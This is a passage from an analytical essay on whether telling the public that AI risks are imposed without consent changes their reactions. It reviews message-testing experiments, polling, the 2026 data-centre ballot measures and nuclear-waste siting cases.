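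The experiment would need many participants because the effects may be small. O'Connor and colleagues' effect of 0.11 standard deviations is a sensible guide, so suppose that the aim is to detect a difference of 0.1. A randomly chosen person from the higher group would then score above one from the lower group only about 53 times in 100. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is

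$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

or about 1,600 after rounding up. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. Because the difference is squared, halving it would quadruple the number of people needed.

Four groups of 1,600 make 6,400 participants. O'Connor and colleagues excluded about 17% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing an attention check or answering too quickly. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 7,700 people to keep 6,400.

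A sample of 1,600 people per group is enough to compare any two messages, and more than enough to compare both "imposed" groups with both "chosen" groups. Testing whether stating a probability changes the effect of the consent frame by 0.1 standard deviations would take about 3,100 people per group, or 12,600 in all, because comparing two differences instead of two averages doubles the variance. With 1,600 per group, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 or larger. Pauer and colleagues note that many studies of this kind of question have too few participants, so the larger sample would be worth paying for.

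Real messages about AI danger often don't mention consent, so the researchers should also include two groups whose warnings don't mention it, one with the number and one without. If these groups react as strongly as those told that nobody asked the public, people probably already assume that the risk is imposed.

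## Do public reactions to AI so far fit the predictions?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares a consent frame with a probability frame for the same AI danger. The evidence so far comes from tests of other messages and from local elections, so it bears on the three accounts only indirectly.

Campaigners' statements don't help much in testing the predictions, because they usually mix the lack of consent with other complaints. In the Future of Life Institute's press release on superintelligence, for example, Hardin said that companies are pursuing the technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent".

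### The closest tests

Some political videos come close to a consent frame. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, includes the script of one. The narrator says that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, that "what happens next is a choice", and that big companies would choose to fire everyone and keep the profits. The narrator promises guaranteed jobs, health care and housing, which corporations and billionaires would pay for.

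The firm tested more than 1,000 videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026. Populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. This roughly fits the wrongdoing account, because the script accuses companies of deciding other people's futures for their own gain. But the script also includes a frightening number and an offer of free health care, and either could have persuaded viewers. The firm also measured support for a party, not anger or how much risk people would accept.

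In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested wording more carefully. They had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either recommendation systems or large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some read a version that described the software in human terms, and others read the same content without that language. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, including who was to blame when AI caused harm and whether humans might lose control of it. The wording made little or no difference to their answers.

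In the humanlike version of the researchers' pages on recommendation systems, the systems influence what people buy and watch, while in the other version, companies use the systems to influence people. This change is relevant to consent because a consent frame also draws attention to the companies. The change alone barely affected whom readers blamed, but the pages were neutral explanations and didn't accuse the companies of anything.

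Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a claim that it might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, and their views shifted substantially. So reading something alarming about AI just once can change people's minds, while rewording a neutral text does very little. The effect of a consent frame is probably somewhere in between, since it is an accusation that companies are imposing a risk, but many readers may learn nothing new from it.

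### Jobs, children and extinction

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages with 1,063 participants, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. A typical message came up three or four times per person.

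Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages on the other three themes as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract says that it came last in every demographic group, but the detailed results show it fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues varied the theme and the tactic, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story. Consent was not among the themes or tactics they describe, so the test did not vary whether a danger was imposed. Choice also can't easily explain the ranking, because all six themes involve dangers that most people would not choose, such as losing a job to software.

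The results for inequality are more informative. If people object to imposed risks mainly because they are unfair, messages about who gains and who loses from AI should do well. They did poorly overall, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to them more strongly than to any other theme. However, each theme had only three messages, so a single badly written one could have lowered the score for inequality or existential risk. This happened with mental health, where an unpopular message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore" pulled down the average. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

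The method also measures only how messages compare with one another. If a message about jobs would persuade 60 people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 55, the extinction message would lose most comparisons even though it works nearly as well. A message that wins may still not lead people to act. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

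The consent frame might still appeal to some people. In a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues also describe, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Respondents tended to see AI as something that happens to them. A message saying that nobody asked them would fit that feeling well, but we can't tell from the 18 messages whether it would lead anyone to act.

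### What headlines about extinction change

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing social biases. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim with three online experiments on 10,800 people. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

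Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would read consistently. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various effects, how likely those effects were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. Not every experiment included every rating.

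The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with no headlines. A star marks a result that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
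|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | -0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there is little sign that they made people care less about present harms. The only result that suggests they did is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found a small change in the other direction.

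These effects are modest. The shift of 0.28 is 7% of the distance from 1 to 5, and the shift of 0.31 is about 3% of the distance from 1 to 10. They also come from comparing five alarming stories with no stories. Mentioning consent in an otherwise identical warning would probably have a smaller effect, which is another reason for a direct experiment to have thousands of participants.

The headlines did not vary consent either, so the experiments can't distinguish between the three accounts. They do show that an ordinary warning changes what people believe AI can do. All three accounts predict that telling people nobody agreed to a risk will leave their estimate of its probability roughly the same. But a real campaign message would usually also warn of the danger, and if its readers then gave a higher probability, the warning could be the whole reason.

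### If dread matters most, why does extinction rank so low?

Extinction came last among the six themes, and participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment thought AI was less able and less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm. These results seem at odds with the rating studies, in which dread was the best predictor of perceived risk, because few outcomes sound more dreadful than human extinction.

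Disbelief explains much of this. Many people doubt that an AI able to kill everyone will ever exist, so they may feel little dread of it. Participants in the rating studies judged the danger of things everybody knows exist, such as handguns and nuclear power, so the studies never showed that people dread dangers they don't believe in.

But disbelief is a problem for probability neglect, which predicts that even a small chance of extinction would worry people intensely. Perhaps the outcome is too hard to imagine to arouse much feeling. The result for weapons of mass destruction fits this explanation, because messages about them also concern mass death but did better. There are no pictures of an AI takeover like the ones most people have seen of nuclear explosions. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that wars in the news also helped those messages.

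Another of Hoes and Gilardi's findings is harder to reconcile with a theory that gives dread the most weight. Participants rated existential harm about as significant as immediate harm when asked how significant each would be *if it happened*. With that wording, doubt that a catastrophe will occur shouldn't affect the answer. The scale may be partly responsible, because someone who rates widespread job losses 9 out of 10 can rate extinction only one point higher. Still, a person who had really pictured the end of humanity would presumably use that extra point. Many participants may have answered quickly, as some Germans probably did when they judged AI hiring software riskier for them than AI that destroys humanity.

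Even people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't seem to treat it as a priority. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% of all voters thought so but did not name AI as one of their two top issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Since 6% of all voters named AI, about 4% named it without thinking extinction likely, which is between 5% and 6% of the other voters. The percentages are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but voters who thought extinction likely were apparently hardly any more likely than others to call AI a top issue.

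Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, but had risen in importance more than any other over the previous year. Its surveys also suggest that people's worries about AI are partly about whether the government will protect them. In March 2026, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, while 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year. The second question covers a much shorter period, which may explain some of the gap. The rest might reflect anger at those in charge, which would fit the wrongdoing account.

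### The data centre votes

Unlike survey answers, votes have consequences, and Americans have recently voted on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict their construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters backed restrictions in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centres.

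This looks like resistance to an imposed hazard, because neighbours have to live with a project that a company proposes and officials approve. The neighbours also have many other reasons to object. According to Trapnell, voters told reporters that they were worried about water, electricity, noise, land use and strain on the local grid. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. People could have all these worries even if the whole town had invited the data centre.

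Unfairness is another complaint. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, Texas, who said rural voters understood that the people closing their schools for lack of money "are also giving billions to data centers". Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost the state $3.3 billion. On the proxy account, higher bills for residents and tax breaks for companies would be enough to explain the votes, without a separate objection to a lack of choice.

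There is some evidence that people also minded having no say. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists local control and electricity costs among the concerns behind the vote. In Festus, Missouri, where residents were fighting a $6 billion project, a Republican county candidate won a primary after criticising how officials had communicated about the project, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. The candidate's rivals had made no recorded statement on it. Giving citizens more say over data centres was also among the policies that tested well in Engagious's focus groups.

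None of this shows how many voters cared about having a say, or how much. Betz's list doesn't rank the concerns, and the Festus candidate may have won because no one else talked about the project. An exit poll could ask voters whether they would still have opposed the data centre if it had left their bills and water supply unchanged, and whether they would have accepted it if the town had approved it first.

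Some of the measures gave residents a say over future projects. In August 2025 the city council of Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved an agreement for a $15 billion data centre campus, which OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Opponents responded with a ballot initiative, according to Ballotpedia. It requires the city to get voters' approval before creating special tax districts for projects that cost $10 million or more. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) reports that it passed by about two to one in April 2026. This is the clearest sign that lack of choice mattered, because opponents responded to a decision by officials by requiring a public vote. But the initiative was also a practical way to block projects that people disliked for other reasons, and Katzenberger describes it as a possible model for activists who want to do that.

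Other places banned data centres outright. In Monterey Park, California, 88% voted for a citywide ban (10,321 votes to 1,362), which only another vote can lift, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. If people had objected only to not being asked, a right to vote on each project would have been enough. The bans suggest that many of them didn't want a data centre on any terms. But they might also have distrusted the officials who would negotiate the next one, so a ban doesn't prove that the lack of choice was unimportant.

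These towns aren't a random sample of the country, since measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. But opposition extends well beyond the places that voted. In a Bowling Green State University poll from October, 71% of people across Ohio supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

The votes are much weaker evidence of how people view catastrophic risk. The complaints that reporters recorded were about a building and its effects on the neighbourhood, and a voter in Piqua could vote to ban data centres there while dismissing the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

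### Nuclear waste and the right to refuse

If people object to a hazard because they have no choice about it, giving a community the right to refuse should make it more willing to accept one. Countries have tried to find places to bury nuclear waste both with and without giving communities that right.

In 1987 the United States Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to investigate for disposing of the country's most radioactive waste, over the state's objections. Nevada vetoed the project in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto. In 2010, after decades of work and billions of dollars, the federal government moved to abandon it.

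Sweden's nuclear waste company instead looked for municipalities willing to host a repository. Two in the north, Storuman and Malå, voted no in referendums in the 1990s, and the company went elsewhere. Östhammar, which already had a nuclear power station, allowed detailed investigations. Its council could have vetoed the repository but voted to accept it in 2020.

The Swedish approach worked better, but this doesn't show that having a choice made anyone less opposed to the waste. As in the capsule experiment at Jülich, the people who chose the hazard may have been those who minded it least. Storuman and Malå also had a choice, and both refused. Östhammar also had experience of nuclear power and local jobs that depended on it, so it might have been receptive under any procedure. The reason may not matter much to a government that needs a site, since a right to refuse is useful even if it only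 finds the town that objects least.

A 1993 Swiss survey provides better evidence about compensation. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository that the authorities were considering for their village. About 51% said yes, but support fell to about 25% when the researchers added that residents would receive a yearly payment. On the proxy account, a share of the benefits should make an imposed risk easier to accept, so the payment should have raised support. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that people who had been willing to accept the waste as a civic duty stopped seeing it as one when they were offered money.

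An AI company that offered the public a share of its profits might get a similar reaction, particularly from people who already think it has behaved badly. Sweden's solution would be hard to copy for a catastrophic risk. The waste company could accept refusals from Storuman and Malå because it needed only one willing municipality, and the towns that refused did not have to host the repository. An AI developer that had the consent of one town, or even one country, would still expose everyone else to the risk.
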